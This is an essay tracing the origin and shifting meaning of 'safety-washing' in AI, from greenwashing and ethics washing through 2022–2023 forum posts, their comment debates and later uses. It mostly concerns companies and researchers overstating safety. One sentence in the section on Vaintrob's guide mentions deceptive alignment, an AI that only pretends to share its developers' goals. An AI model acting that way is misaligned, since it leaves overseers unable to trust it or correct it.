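# The Term "Safety-Washing" in AI: Where It Came From and How Its Meaning Changed

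## Greenwashing, ethics washing and the groups that argue about AI safety

Safety-washing means presenting AI work, products or policies as safer, or more safety-minded, than they are. *Beware safety-washing*, one of two forum posts that set out the term in 2022 and 2023, gives the example of a company that founds a safety team, shows it off in interviews and gives it little power. The word is an accusation, and people who use it believe that outsiders have the wrong impression of how safe something is. People have since used it in conflicting ways, largely because they disagree about what safety is. The term was modeled on greenwashing. People who write about AI were already using a similar term, ethics washing, by 2018.

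### Greenwashing

Greenwashing is misleadingly presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. Most accounts credit the word to Jay Westerveld, an American environmentalist and field biologist. *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025) describes how Westerveld found a card in his room at a resort in Fiji. It bore a green recycling symbol and asked guests to help save the planet by hanging up any towel they would use again. The hotel stood to save on laundry, and it was expanding at the time with little regard for the land around it. Westerveld mocked this in a 1986 essay, "It all comes out in the greenwash". In a 2011 interview, he recalled taking "green" from Germany's Green Party and said the compound just came to him, "kind of like whitewashing".

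The date is less certain than the anecdote. Gatti and colleagues put the first mention in 1986 and then, a few pages later, in the early 1980s, and they take the essay's best-known line from a piece published in 2022. The Oxford English Dictionary's entry for the noun "greenwash", reproduced in Gardenvisit's *The Oxford English Dictionary offers this useful definition of greenwash (n)*, has a first quotation from September 1987, in which the British botanist David Bellamy thanked god for greenwash because it came with some very good nature reserves. Word Spy, a website that tracks new words, has a verb, "greenwash the public", from 1989, and Merriam-Webster's *Greenwashing* entry gives 1990. These later dates don't rule out Westerveld's essay as the origin, because a dictionary's date marks the earliest example its editors have found, and these three were dating slightly different forms of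 the word. But Bellamy was using it within about a year of the essay, and the quotation doesn't show whether he got it from Westerveld.

*Beware safety-washing* quotes Investopedia, a financial reference site, for the claim that the term "greenwashing" originated in the 1960s, when hotels began putting out towel notices. This almost certainly confuses the practice with the word. The story is recognisably Westerveld's, moved back two decades. The Christian Science Monitor's *No more glossing over ‘greenwashing’* dates the environmental sense of "green" to the 1970s and "greenwashing" to a decade later. Companies did begin to advertise themselves as clean in the 1960s, but critics had other names for this, such as "ecopornography", used by the former advertising executive Jerry Mander. It would be easy to make the same mistake about "safety-washing", because firms were exaggerating the safety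 of their products long before anyone had this word for it.

### A pattern for making words

The other "-washing" terms derive from "whitewashing". The Christian Science Monitor traces that word to the sixteenth century, when it meant coating a wall with a cheap white paint. The figurative sense of covering up faults came later. Humanewashing is the use of labels such as "humanely raised", or a picture of a rustic farm, to sell meat and eggs from animals kept in industrial conditions. AI washing is overstating how much AI a product contains. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with safety-washing, since a firm can be guilty of AI washing without having any AI.

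There are many other "washing" words. Gatti and colleagues devote nearly a hundred pages to them, plus a short dictionary, and their bibliography includes works on bee washing, sugarwashing and COVID-washing. They write that greenwashing takes two parties, one who puts out a misleading message and one who calls it misleading, and that it falls in a moral grey area short of outright fraud. The same applies to the other kinds of washing, so a history of any of these words is mostly about the people who made the accusations.

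People are still coining "-washing" terms. Harcourt (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, introduced "us-washing" in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* for the habit of blaming AI for our own faults. Harcourt had to explain the word at some length, perhaps partly because it breaks the usual pattern. The first half of "greenwashing" or "humanewashing" names the virtue being claimed, whereas the "us" in "us-washing" names who is being made to look good. "Safety-washing" follows the usual pattern, so anyone who knows "greenwashing" can guess what it means, or could coin it independently.

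### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethics principles, boards or language to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing practice. It is the term most similar to safety-washing, in both subject and form, and has a much larger academic literature.

An early work in that literature is a short chapter by Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that governments and companies had come to treat ethics as the soft alternative to law, so that "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved while declining any responsibility for a scandal in which it had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. She blamed the British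 government. Wagner's footnote for the term "ethics washing" cites a recorded talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, so the phrase was in spoken use by then, though Wagner does not claim that Marsden invented it.

Wagner's main example is the European Commission, which planned to write AI ethics guidelines "on the basis of" the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it didn't simply enforce the Charter. Once a right becomes an ethical guideline, companies can choose whether to honour it, and a person whose right they ignore has no legal remedy. The Commission hinted that stricter rules might follow, but didn't say what would trigger them. As Wagner read it, companies would have to violate these "potential" rights often and publicly before the Commission made them binding.

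He did not want to throw ethics out, and proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- The people it affects take part early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees it.
- Its authors are open about how and why they reach decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards, and its authors can justify choosing those over others.
- It does not stand in for fundamental or human rights.
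- It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Most of these concern procedure, so an outsider can check them without having to guess at anybody's motives.

The guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. The best-known attack on them came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had worked on them as a member of the Commission's 52-person expert group. His op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, called the result "ethical white-washing" but also the best document in the world on the subject. The title of the German version referred to ethics washing machines. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* contains longer extracts, which describe ethics debates as decoration for an investment strategy. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a blog post by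 someone who had drafted texts for the group with Metzinger, quotes and endorses another passage, which says that industry cultivates such debates "to buy time".

Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members of the group for *No red lines*. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They listed autonomous weapons research, scoring of citizens, identification of individuals by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pushed to remove the term, and the final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies among the 52 members, or 26 including the lobby associations, and four experts in ethics.

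This is good evidence that industry weakened the document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also in the group, backs Metzinger's account, and the head of the lobby association she named declined to comment. The evidence of motive is weaker, and Metzinger's charge depends on motive, because he says companies join ethical debates to postpone or prevent laws. He was also complaining about the loss of his own work. He said much the same about a $7.5 million gift from Facebook for an AI ethics centre in Munich. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, told Times Higher Education (*Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*, 2019) that the centre had no obligation to Facebook, and that what counts in ethics is the outcome, whatever the donor's motives. That is a fair reply to an accusation about sincerity, but it doesn't show that the outcome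 will be good.

"Ethics washing" also had more than one sense. Wagner and Metzinger both treat regulators as its audience. Harcourt later defined it as appearing to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with a meaningless seal of approval, a definition that doesn't mention regulators.

The charge of ethics washing also produced a backlash. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepted that ethics washing by technology companies was on the rise, but argued that condemning it had led critics into "ethics bashing", the trivialising of ethics and moral philosophy. Bietti traced this to three misunderstandings: critics take ethics to be a communications strategy that hides bad behaviour, take philosophy to be a rival to political representation and organising, and dismiss moral philosophy as ivory-tower work on problems that need practical answers. For Bietti,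 ethics is a way of inquiring into what ought to be done, and an ethics board is an institution that may or may not carry out that inquiry. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Van Maanen (2022) granted the distinction but suggested that companies may find ethics easy to misuse partly because of the kind on offer, which consists largely of lists of principles. He cites a controlled study, reported by Thilo Hagendorff, in which ethical guidelines had no effect on how software engineers behaved.

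### Four groups and what they mean by safety

The EU expert group also argued over long-term risks, a dispute that had little to do with industry. Metzinger and others had written a section on these risks, including systems so intelligent that they become independent of people. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in. It was reduced to a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. People who agreed that AI needed ethical limits disagreed about which dangers to include, and much of the later argument over safety-washing reflects the same division.

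Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Many do this work because of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, and they use "safety" mainly to mean preventing such a catastrophe. *Beware safety-washing* therefore counts it as a form of washing when a company uses "safety" to mean that an AI is unbiased and not hateful.

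Machine-learning researchers who build benchmarks, or standard tests, use "safety" to mean something a test can score, such as how truthful a model is or how well it resists misuse.

AI ethics researchers study how AI systems already in use harm people, for instance when software that sorts job applications marks women down. For them, a safe system is one that does not cause such harm, though many prefer to talk about fairness, accountability or justice.

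System safety engineering developed in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its engineers use "safety" to mean a property of a whole system in use, including its operators, procedures and surroundings, so in their view a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe.

The labels are loose, and some people fit two of them. Metzinger criticised ethics washing and worried about superintelligence in the same month.

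Alignment researchers and benchmark builders also distinguish safety from capabilities, which are an AI system's general abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and coding. A model that gets better at chemistry has gained a capability and may have become more dangerous, while a model that stops helping people make poisons has become safer without being able to do anything new. Many improvements count as gains in both. A model that knows more will usually say fewer false things, so it will do better on a test of truthfulness even if nobody worked on its honesty. One of the main disputes over safety-washing is whether a developer may call that progress in safety.

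### Evidence for the history of a word

A dated text is the firmest evidence. It proves that somebody was using the word by a certain day, but not that nobody used it earlier, as the differing dictionary dates for "greenwash" show. Recollections can explain where a coiner got the idea, which a dated text rarely does, but they come late and tend to be neater than what happened. Westerveld's came 25 years after the essay, and he had the most to gain from the credit. A citation is good evidence that one writer had come across another's use of a word, but a missing citation means much less, because few people footnote a word whose meaning seems obvious.

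Critical essays are the best source for what a writer means by a word, but the writer is usually arguing for that meaning, and one essay is a poor guide to how other people use the word. Press reports and company statements reach far more people, but reporters paraphrase and editors write the headlines, so a word in an article may not be one that the person in the story used. Quantitative studies can test whether the practice that accusers describe really happens, for example whether tests presented as safety tests measure something else, but they don't show who coined the word or how it spread. Linguists and dictionary makers can show how readily people form new words with a pattern like "-washing". The more readily they do, the harder it is to tell whether a particular writer borrowed "safety-washing" or coined it independently.

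## The forum posts that set out the term, and forum use since

Adam Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a two-minute post published on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. On 13 January 2023, Lizka Vaintrob published *Beware safety-washing* on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. Her post is longer and works as a guide to spotting the practice. Most of the later disagreements about the word already appear in the comments on these two posts.

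### Scholl's post

Scholl's post opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. He wrote that Chevron spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. In a footnote, he attributed this claim to *The Corporate Planet*, a book he found critical of Chevron, and said he wouldn't be shocked if the claim were misleading. He had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, and he found the sums plausible.

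He then turned to hotel towel signs, the kind Westerveld had mocked in the 1980s, and judged them less harshly. He guessed that their net effect on the environment is mildly positive and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. But he suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper, and that Chevron would care less about butterflies if environmental regulation cost it less. On this account, people are greenwashing if their concern for the environment rises and falls with their costs, even if they don't lie and the outcome isn't bad.

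AI alignment was attracting more money, attention and people every year, and Scholl expected this to reward people for misleadingly presenting themselves or their projects as more "alignment-friendly" than they were. He thought this had already begun and gave one example.

He defined greenwashing but not safetywashing, leaving readers to work out the new term by replacing environmental responsibility with alignment. The term itself, however, uses the word "safety". An alignment researcher might not notice the difference, but people who use "safety" to mean something else could adopt the term without reading the post and apply it to their own concerns.

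Scholl called his proposal a "handle", meaning a short name that makes a pattern easier to notice and so to avoid. His mention of avoiding it suggests he was writing partly for people in the field who might do it themselves.

### The unnamed company

Scholl's one AI example was a newly launched "capabilities company" that planned to train transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to use every API in the world. (An API is an interface that lets one program operate another.) He quoted the company as calling this the "safest path to general intelligence". As he understood the argument, the company would collect feedback about what people want, which might help with alignment. People also often want AI to act in the physical world, which is easier for a system that can use all the APIs. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but added that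 he had talked to nobody there, knew only what was on its website and might be missing something.

The company was probably Adept, which launched on 26 April 2022, nine weeks before the post, with $65 million from investors. Its chief executive, David Luan, announced that it was training a model "to use every software tool and API that people use today". That closely matches the company in the post, but the identification is still an inference. The launch announcement describes the product as a "practical path to general intelligence" and doesn't contain the word "safest", but Scholl was quoting a website, which may have had different wording.

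That spring, Niki Parmar, Adept's chief technology officer, said "our foundation is inherently safer to begin with" in Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022). Her reason was that the model would do common, repetitive jobs in existing software, so the team could define and measure the right output. She was speaking about the criticism that large language models repeat human biases, a problem Adept hoped to limit by training mostly on material about software tools. Her argument is reasonable for biased output, but it doesn't address Scholl's worry about whether general AI would remain safe once it could operate everything. If Adept was the company he had in mind, he and Parmar may have meant different things by "safe", and neither text shows that Adept was insincere.

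One commenter, jimrandomh, could hardly imagine the argument fooling a smart person. He still thought such claims mattered, because they would hinder people trying to pressure companies through politicians or the public, and would help capabilities researchers live with their misgivings. He also thought that a company can make a safety claim mainly to affiliate itself with the AI safety camp. In that case, he argued, the claim's absurdity matters only if somebody objects, and few people have time to criticise the strategies of second- and third-tier AI companies.

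### X-risk sheets

The comment with the most votes came from Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who later co-wrote a study of safety benchmarks with "safetywashing" in its title. He replied to Scholl that his group had already introduced a remedy, the X-risk sheet, which is a questionnaire to include in any paper that researchers claim reduces existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. Researchers must explain their thinking and collect evidence that they aren't just advancing capabilities. Hendrycks linked to an example from a paper his group had put online the day before. He had evidently been worried about the practice before he read Scholl's term for it.

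A user called Bird Concept replied that the sheets would probably make the problem worse, and compared them to the safety forms that psychology undergraduates fill in before running a study. Nearly everyone did the study they had wanted to do anyway, then bent the form to fit just before the deadline. Bird Concept also quoted from the sheet Hendrycks had linked to, which was for a paper on forecasting. It said the work could help settle factual questions that influence political leaders, which would leave humanity better placed to handle the turbulence that AI causes. Bird Concept objected that at this level of abstraction, almost any AI paper helps with existential risk in some corner case. Bird Concept was speaking from experience, having spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI, then stopped after deciding that the work didn't really matter for alignment.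 Bird Concept added that if the sheets caught on, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something.

TW123, who worked for Hendrycks but was not speaking for him, accepted that people would exploit the questionnaires, but thought that blog posts, social influence and vagueness were easier to exploit. TW123 argued that researchers can tell a funder one story and a colleague another in conversation, whereas everyone reads the same questionnaire. Researchers whose paper is mostly about capabilities must either admit it or put a contorted argument in writing, where others can refute it. TW123 didn't want every conference to require the questionnaires. They should be included in papers that claimed to be about AI safety or sought AI safety money, and TW123 thought this wouldn't push anyone else into talking about safety.

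TW123 also complained that Bird Concept hadn't really explained what was wrong with the forecasting paper. That was a little unfair, given the two years on the forecasting platform. But Bird Concept could quote a weak argument only because the sheet had required the authors to write one down, which supports TW123's case. The sheet doesn't work by itself, and TW123 conceded that it can't help funders who merely check that the boxes are filled in. In July 2022 the sheet was only weeks old, and neither side had any evidence of how funders would treat it.

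### Washing without lying

The comment with the second-highest score, by MathiasKB, shifted the term's target to people working in AI policy, including himself. He had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament. He now thought he had been looking for something that "looks like contributing to AI safety", with only a strained idea of how it would lead to safe AI. He was horrified that most people he spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes. They defended their work by its indirect benefits, such as building the field, improving norms or gaining positions of influence. He accepted that these benefits are real and important, but thought people should be very sceptical of work whose direct effects look unpromising. He compared such work to banning plastic straws, which makes people feel that they are helping the climate without addressing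 the main causes of warming.

In this account, the people doing the work have the false impression, and nobody is trying to fool the public. Scholl replied that he shared the worry, and that in AI it is surprisingly easy to make things worse by accident. He thought people often conclude that working on capabilities will somehow help with safety just because an organisation's leaders give lip service to safety, even when the organisation spends little on it and is actively trying to push AI forward.

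TW123 disagreed with MathiasKB about indirect effects, which are often very large. Anyone can calculate that plastic straws are a tiny part of the problem, but TW123 didn't think that was remotely true of AI policy. Their disagreement is about what works, so finding out who is sincere can't resolve it.

A charge of greenwashing normally implies that somebody gains from a false impression, but MathiasKB used "safety-washing" to describe a false impression without implying that anyone gained from it. His use of the term is also direct evidence of the post's influence, because he credited the post with helping him name what he had been doing.

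Another commenter, Valentine, explained both kinds of washing by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it. If funders reward signs of concern about safety, they will get more signs, but not necessarily more concern. Scholl offered a more practical test, which was to ask whether somebody who professes concern about alignment hopes you will react like the marine mammals in a DuPont advertisement, which dance to Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" at the release of double-hulled oil tankers.

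### Spellings and narrower terms

Some readers of Scholl's post suggested other forms of the term. The user steven0461 thought "safewashing" was less awkward and a closer parallel to "greenwashing", but noted that people say "AI safety" more often than "safe AI". Another reader preferred "safe washing" and joked that they should make a huge issue of it and split the community in two. Vaintrob didn't know which spelling was better or more common and used a hyphen. The forums never settled on one spelling. A commenter under Vaintrob's post wrote "safewashing", and in 2025 people were still writing "safety washing" as two words.

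Andrew Critch made a more substantial suggestion, that people say "existential safety" or "x-safety" more often. A narrower term is harder for a company to claim on the basis of other good work. TW123 agreed, and preferred "existential safety" even to "alignment", which is slippery and can sometimes improve without clearly reducing existential risk. This is a problem for Scholl's post, where the misleading claim is about being alignment-friendly, because a project could truthfully claim that without reducing the risk.

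### Vaintrob's guide

Vaintrob had drafted her post before she noticed Scholl's, and published it anyway because hers was more detailed and some Effective Altruism Forum readers might have missed his. Her definition in *Beware safety-washing* covers the false impressions that products or practices are "safe" and that safety is a big priority for a company.

The two halves of this definition need different evidence. A critic who says a product isn't safe has to show how it fails, while one who says safety is a low priority can look at how much the company spends on it and whether the safety staff can stop a release. Only one of these claims may be true of a company, since a firm that cares little about safety may still sell something harmless.

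Two of her four tactics, the showcase safety team and the use of "safety" to mean a lack of bias, have already come up. Another is to pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient and focus on that. The fourth, promoting the idea that AI safety concerns are crazy, doesn't fit well with the others. Ridicule may let a company avoid spending money on safety, as washing does, but it has little in common with putting a rustic farm on an egg carton, because a company that ridicules a worry isn't pretending to share it.

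Vaintrob considered in a footnote why a company would fake safety if its own AI might be dangerous to everyone, including its staff. She suggested that the company may think the concerns are overblown and treat safety work as a way to appease the people who hold them, or that it may have short-sighted incentives. Another footnote repeats a classification from a Forbes article on ethics washing, which she had only skimmed. It divides ethics washers into those who act from ignorance, those whose good motives have stretched or slipped, those who spin the truth and those who brazenly lie. She didn't apply the classification to AI safety, but it would have covered both MathiasKB and the companies she had in mind.

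She expected four kinds of harm:

- **Confusion.** Words lose their meaning, and people who want to help lose sight of what matters, like environmentalists who concentrate on reusing towels.
- **Accidental harm.** People work for or fund harmful companies because they don't know what the companies are doing.
- **False security.** People think the problem is under control and prepare less for it.
- **Thwarted incentive.** A company that can win approval with a label has less reason to do the work the label describes.

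Her specific examples come from the environment and food. The post's only data come from a food marketing firm's survey, which she quotes from a Vox article. In the survey, claims about animal welfare and "natural" production made over half of consumers more inclined to buy meat, dairy products or eggs. This suggests that labels can sell food, but it provides little evidence about AI, where the audience for a safety claim may be a regulator or a job applicant.

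As remedies, Vaintrob suggested more specific terms (again "existential safety"), outside reviews of people's work, and standards like Certified Humane, an animal-welfare certification scheme. She warned that companies might game the standards. She wanted people to call out safety-washing. She also wanted them to criticise organisations for harmful things they do and explain why the safety work they showcase doesn't make up for it. This second kind of criticism is easier to support because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. She guessed that none of this was the most valuable thing for most people to work on.

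One commenter who had studied the Fair Trade movement thought its history was weak evidence for limiting AI companies' influence over safety decisions. When major companies joined Fair Trade, existing standards seem to have weakened and lax certification schemes seem to have multiplied. The commenter still thought that AI companies had to be involved. On LessWrong, where Vaintrob had cross-posted the piece, a reader thought that anyone who could stop companies from safety-washing could probably also solve deceptive alignment, the problem of an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Both problems require outsiders to tell real concern from pretense.

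### The "bludgeon" objection

The most probing criticism under *Beware safety-washing* came from a commenter who agreed that companies would do it, since marketing yourself as good is always cheaper than being good, but thought the comparison with greenwashing did not hold. The commenter argued that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, but that it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing AI safety wrong, because nobody knows the correct approach. The commenter also rejected Vaintrob's example about bias, arguing that anyone who wants a harmless AI in the future should learn to make one that is harmless now. The commenter feared that people would use the word as "a bludgeon" against anyone who disagreed with them about the best approach.

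Vaintrob called this a good point, though she doubted that people know the right approach to humane food or the climate as well as the commenter implied. She accepted that work on bias can be relevant, and distinguished several reasons for doing it. A developer may study how to stop a system from saying sexist things as practice for stopping it from killing everyone. Another may care about sexism for its own sake, which she thought very good but a different goal. She objected only to a third case, in which a developer finds AI safety too hard, notices that people also worry about sexism, and works on that under the name of "safety".

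The commenter answered with a case that her list had missed. A researcher looks into AI risk and concludes that misuse and misalignment could do great damage, from more sexism to many deaths caused by faulty weapons or medical systems. But the researcher finds the arguments for existential risk flimsy, and so works on nearer dangers. The commenter held this view and knew of many others who did, some perhaps secretly. Such people are making AI safer, but they would be open to the accusation if they said so.

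I think the objection succeeds against two of Vaintrob's tactics and fails against a third.

People who disagree about the dangers of AI may also disagree about whether an approach is merely convenient, or whether bias counts as safety. But they can still check whether a safety team has any power by asking what it has ever delayed or changed, because the answer doesn't depend on their beliefs about extinction.

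The commenter liked the phrase "existential safety" and thought it would clear up a lot of confusion. Another commenter under the same post thought that Google and OpenAI had done something much worse than safety-washing, which they called "existential safety washing", because having teams that worked on existential safety in the strict sense had placated people who should have been pushing for a moratorium. A more precise term can therefore clarify what a company is claiming, but the company can still use the claim to keep its critics quiet.

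### Later use on the forums

Fourteen later posts and comments link to *Safetywashing*, half of them from 2023 and the latest from March 2026. Links are a poor measure of how often people used the word, since few writers link to a definition of a word they expect readers to know. Oliver Habryka, reviewing the post for LessWrong's look back at 2022, wrote that he had used the term at least once every week or two over the past year. He called it common and didn't know whether he had picked it up from Scholl. A reply claimed that people in AI ethics were using the term in 2018. Another reviewer, trevor, thought the post described something real but didn't prepare readers for how complicated it would be in practice, because both adversaries and wishful thinkers adapt to what people expect of them.

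Commenters posted several of the links to *Beware safety-washing* in response to news about AI companies: Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team that July, and the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in May 2024. The links don't show whether each commenter was making an accusation of safety-washing or questioning one.

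"Align-washing" appeared as a heading in a complaint to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The complainant argued that AI companies would use alignment work to look safety-conscious, and so avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. In the discussion that followed, the complainant suggested that some safety jobs at these companies were close to ceremonial. Someone replied that even a ceremonial safety researcher can see what is going on inside, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch and blow the whistle if necessary. The complainant thought this argument depended on whether any of them would actually do so.

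By September 2025, accusations of safety-washing had extended to people whom many forum users had trusted. A long post accused the researchers who scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and later founded Anthropic, of safety-washing "in effect". The author argued that they had made dangerous models much larger while implying that they could make them safe. The author also used "tractability-washing" for implying that safety research would catch up with capabilities when there was little reason to think so. A reader can accept either charge without believing that the researchers lied, but must agree that the safety work was superficial. The author acknowledged presenting only one side.

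Another forum post from 2025, an unfinished draft, applied the term to governments. Its author was unhappy with the Paris AI Action Summit, whose French hosts had dropped "safety" from the name used for an earlier meeting at Bletchley Park. The summit's statement had one paragraph on "Trust and Safety" and promised further work only on information integrity and transparency. The author thought AI safety had become influential enough to get lip service from governments and companies, but not to make them do more. This implies that safety-washing stops when safety loses its influence, and the author thought the Trump administration no longer felt any need to pretend. One commenter was surprised that a post about safety-washing had so little on Anthropic, or on the effective altruists with a financial stake in AI companies.

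Two of the more recent posts that link to Scholl are about broader questions. Anna Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) argues that large human projects need ethical rules of thumb, much as large programs need standard patterns to keep code manageable. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026) is about outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test new AI systems before release and publish their findings. Its author, who also wants to prevent extinction from superintelligence, argues that this flagship project of the AI safety community has ended up helping AI corporations. Three years earlier, Vaintrob had recommended outside validation as a remedy for safety-washing.

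## Evidence of earlier use and separate invention

Scholl wrote "I propose adopting the handle", which suggests he thought the word was new. No earlier dated text that uses "safety-washing" about AI has turned up. But one person remembers hearing it in 2018, workplace safety researchers were using "safewash" by 2015, and two academics who study construction apparently came up with "safetywashing" independently. Scholl probably thought of the word himself, and his post probably helped spread it on the forums, but he may well not have been the first to use it.

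### A recollection from 2018

In a reply to Habryka's review of the post, a user called jacquesthibs recalled hearing "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, when it seemed well known, at least in that community. Scholl answered that he had searched LessWrong and Google for the keyword before writing and hadn't seen much, though he might have missed something. He thought the word was "a fairly natural riff". jacquesthibs suggested that most of the conversations had been on Twitter and maybe Slack, a workplace chat program, which might explain why Scholl had found little.

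The word could have been common on Slack and Twitter without Scholl finding it, because Slack messages are private and old tweets are hard to search. His search also seems to have been narrow, since he mentions one keyword and people write the word in at least four ways. Habryka's comment has "safetwashing", a typing error that a search for the exact word would miss. And jacquesthibs, who claimed only to have heard the word, had nothing obvious to gain from saying so.

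The main reason for doubt is that "ethics washing" was in use at the same time. Anyone working on AI ethics in 2018 is likely to have heard it, and could easily have confused it with "safetywashing" after reading a page full of that word years later. LessWrong's list of pages that link to Scholl dates the results of the 2022 review to 2 February 2024, so Habryka's comment and the replies probably come from the weeks before that, at least five years after the conversations.

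"Ethics washing" also entered the written record quickly. Wagner used it in print in 2018, and by the following April a local newspaper in Washington state had put "ethics-washing" in the subheading of an Associated Press story by O'Brien and Lerman (2019), *Tech titans declare AI ethics concerns*. If "safety-washing" had been about as well known, it should have appeared in a blog post or a talk. The story also suggests why critics would have preferred "ethics washing". It describes big technology companies that wanted the public to know how carefully they were using AI to analyse faces and build virtual assistants, and the companies called this ethics.

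It is plausible that someone in AI ethics said "safety-washing" in 2018, but less plausible that the term was well known then. A single tweet from that year using the term would confirm that someone had said it.

### Relatives in other industries

Searches of writing about AI, self-driving cars, aviation, workplace safety and product safety found no dated use of "safety-washing" before July 2022. The searches were not exhaustive and could not cover old Twitter or Slack posts, where jacquesthibs remembers the conversations taking place. They did find two closely related terms.

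The older example comes from workplace safety. *Safewash! Risk attenuation and the (Mis)reporting of corporate safety performance to investors* (O’Neill, Flanagan and Clarke, 2016) examines what companies' annual reports reveal about injuries to their workers. The journal issue is from March 2016, but the paper was online by 10 December 2015, when SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Annual Reports can encourage SafeWash!* (2015) quoted it at length.

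Companies in hazardous industries reported more injury measures than other companies, and reported them more often. But investors could learn little from them about whether the companies were preventing serious injuries, because most of the measures were frequency rates that count severe and minor injuries together. For example, if sprains at a mine fall from forty to thirty and deaths rise from none to two while hours worked stay the same, the mine's injury rate improves. O'Neill and colleagues thought managers could use such figures to make the risk seem smaller to investors, and some of the evidence looked to them like a deliberate effort to make serious failures less visible.

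The charge doesn't depend on intent, however. A summary of the research from PRI, a network of investors, attributes the missing information to managers' wide discretion over what they report and how they measure it, and acknowledges that they may leave things out by accident. The paper recommended that companies publish several measures together, covering the number of injuries, the working time lost and the severity of the injuries. It also found support for making such reports mandatory.

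Eight years later, the same blog, SafetyAtWorkBlog, credited this paper with the first use of "safewash" in the field and said the word had appeared elsewhere since, in *Are wellbeing programs “safe washing” their OHS performance?* (2024). (OHS is occupational health and safety.) This is one writer's opinion about one field, but the writer had followed the subject since the paper came out.

"Safewash" differs slightly from "safety-washing" and is aimed at people who run mines and power companies, but the idea is very close. In one respect, the paper that uses it is closer to the 2024 benchmark study than Scholl's post is, since both papers object to a published score that mixes what people care about with something else. There is no sign that anyone in AI had read the paper, and steven0461 didn't mention it when suggesting "safewashing" under Scholl's post.

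The other related term, "autonowashing", comes from self-driving cars. Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with machines, coined it. In *Alex Roy's Glossary of BS in Mobility, Self-Driving and Autonomy (Winter 2019/2020)*, Roy was already scolding readers for using it without crediting her. The consultancy Guidehouse Insights quotes her definition, which covers misleading claims about how much human supervision a partly automated vehicle needs. Its main example is Tesla, for selling a driver-assistance system under the name Autopilot. Roy complains about companies whose demonstrations lead to headlines about a self-driving truck crossing the country, with no mention of the human safety driver on board.

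Autonowashing can get people killed, because a driver who believes the car can drive itself may stop watching the road. But the company is exaggerating the car's autonomy, so Dixon based her word on that. Critics of self-driving cars therefore had their own word by the end of 2019, which may be one reason "safety-washing" doesn't appear in their writing.

### Who took the word from whom

MathiasKB, the policy trainee who credited Scholl's post, is the best-documented case of someone taking the word from Scholl. Some of the people who later linked to the post may have already known the word and wanted a convenient definition.

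Scholl cited Vaintrob's post, *Beware safety-washing*, as evidence that the word was a natural riff, but she may not have coined it independently. In a footnote, she mentions finding his post late but doesn't say where she got the word. Six months had passed since his post, and the two forums share many readers, so she could have heard it from someone who had read Scholl. She also wrote that she didn't know which spelling was "more common", which suggests she thought other people were using the word, unless she added that line after finding his post.

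On the other hand, she could easily have coined the word herself. Her post starts from greenwashing and humanewashing, and the Forbes article she had skimmed lists "ethics fairwashing", which is claiming that an AI is fair when it isn't. She would only have had to replace "fair" with "safety". Her footnote is good evidence that she had the idea for the post independently, but we can only guess whether she also coined the word.

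Habryka, who runs LessWrong, didn't know whether he got the word from Scholl. He described a year of frequent use, roughly 2023, all of it after Scholl's post. His remark is good evidence that the word was common in his circle by then, but it doesn't establish how it got there. He may have read it in the post and forgotten, or picked it up from colleagues who had read the post. In either case, Scholl would still be the source.

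The link that matters most for the word's later use, between the two forum posts and a 2024 machine-learning paper, is also undocumented. *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the word in its abstract and credits nobody with it. Neither post is among its 144 references, although the paper does cite informal sources, including an online essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, a Vox article and the FAQ of a Reddit community.

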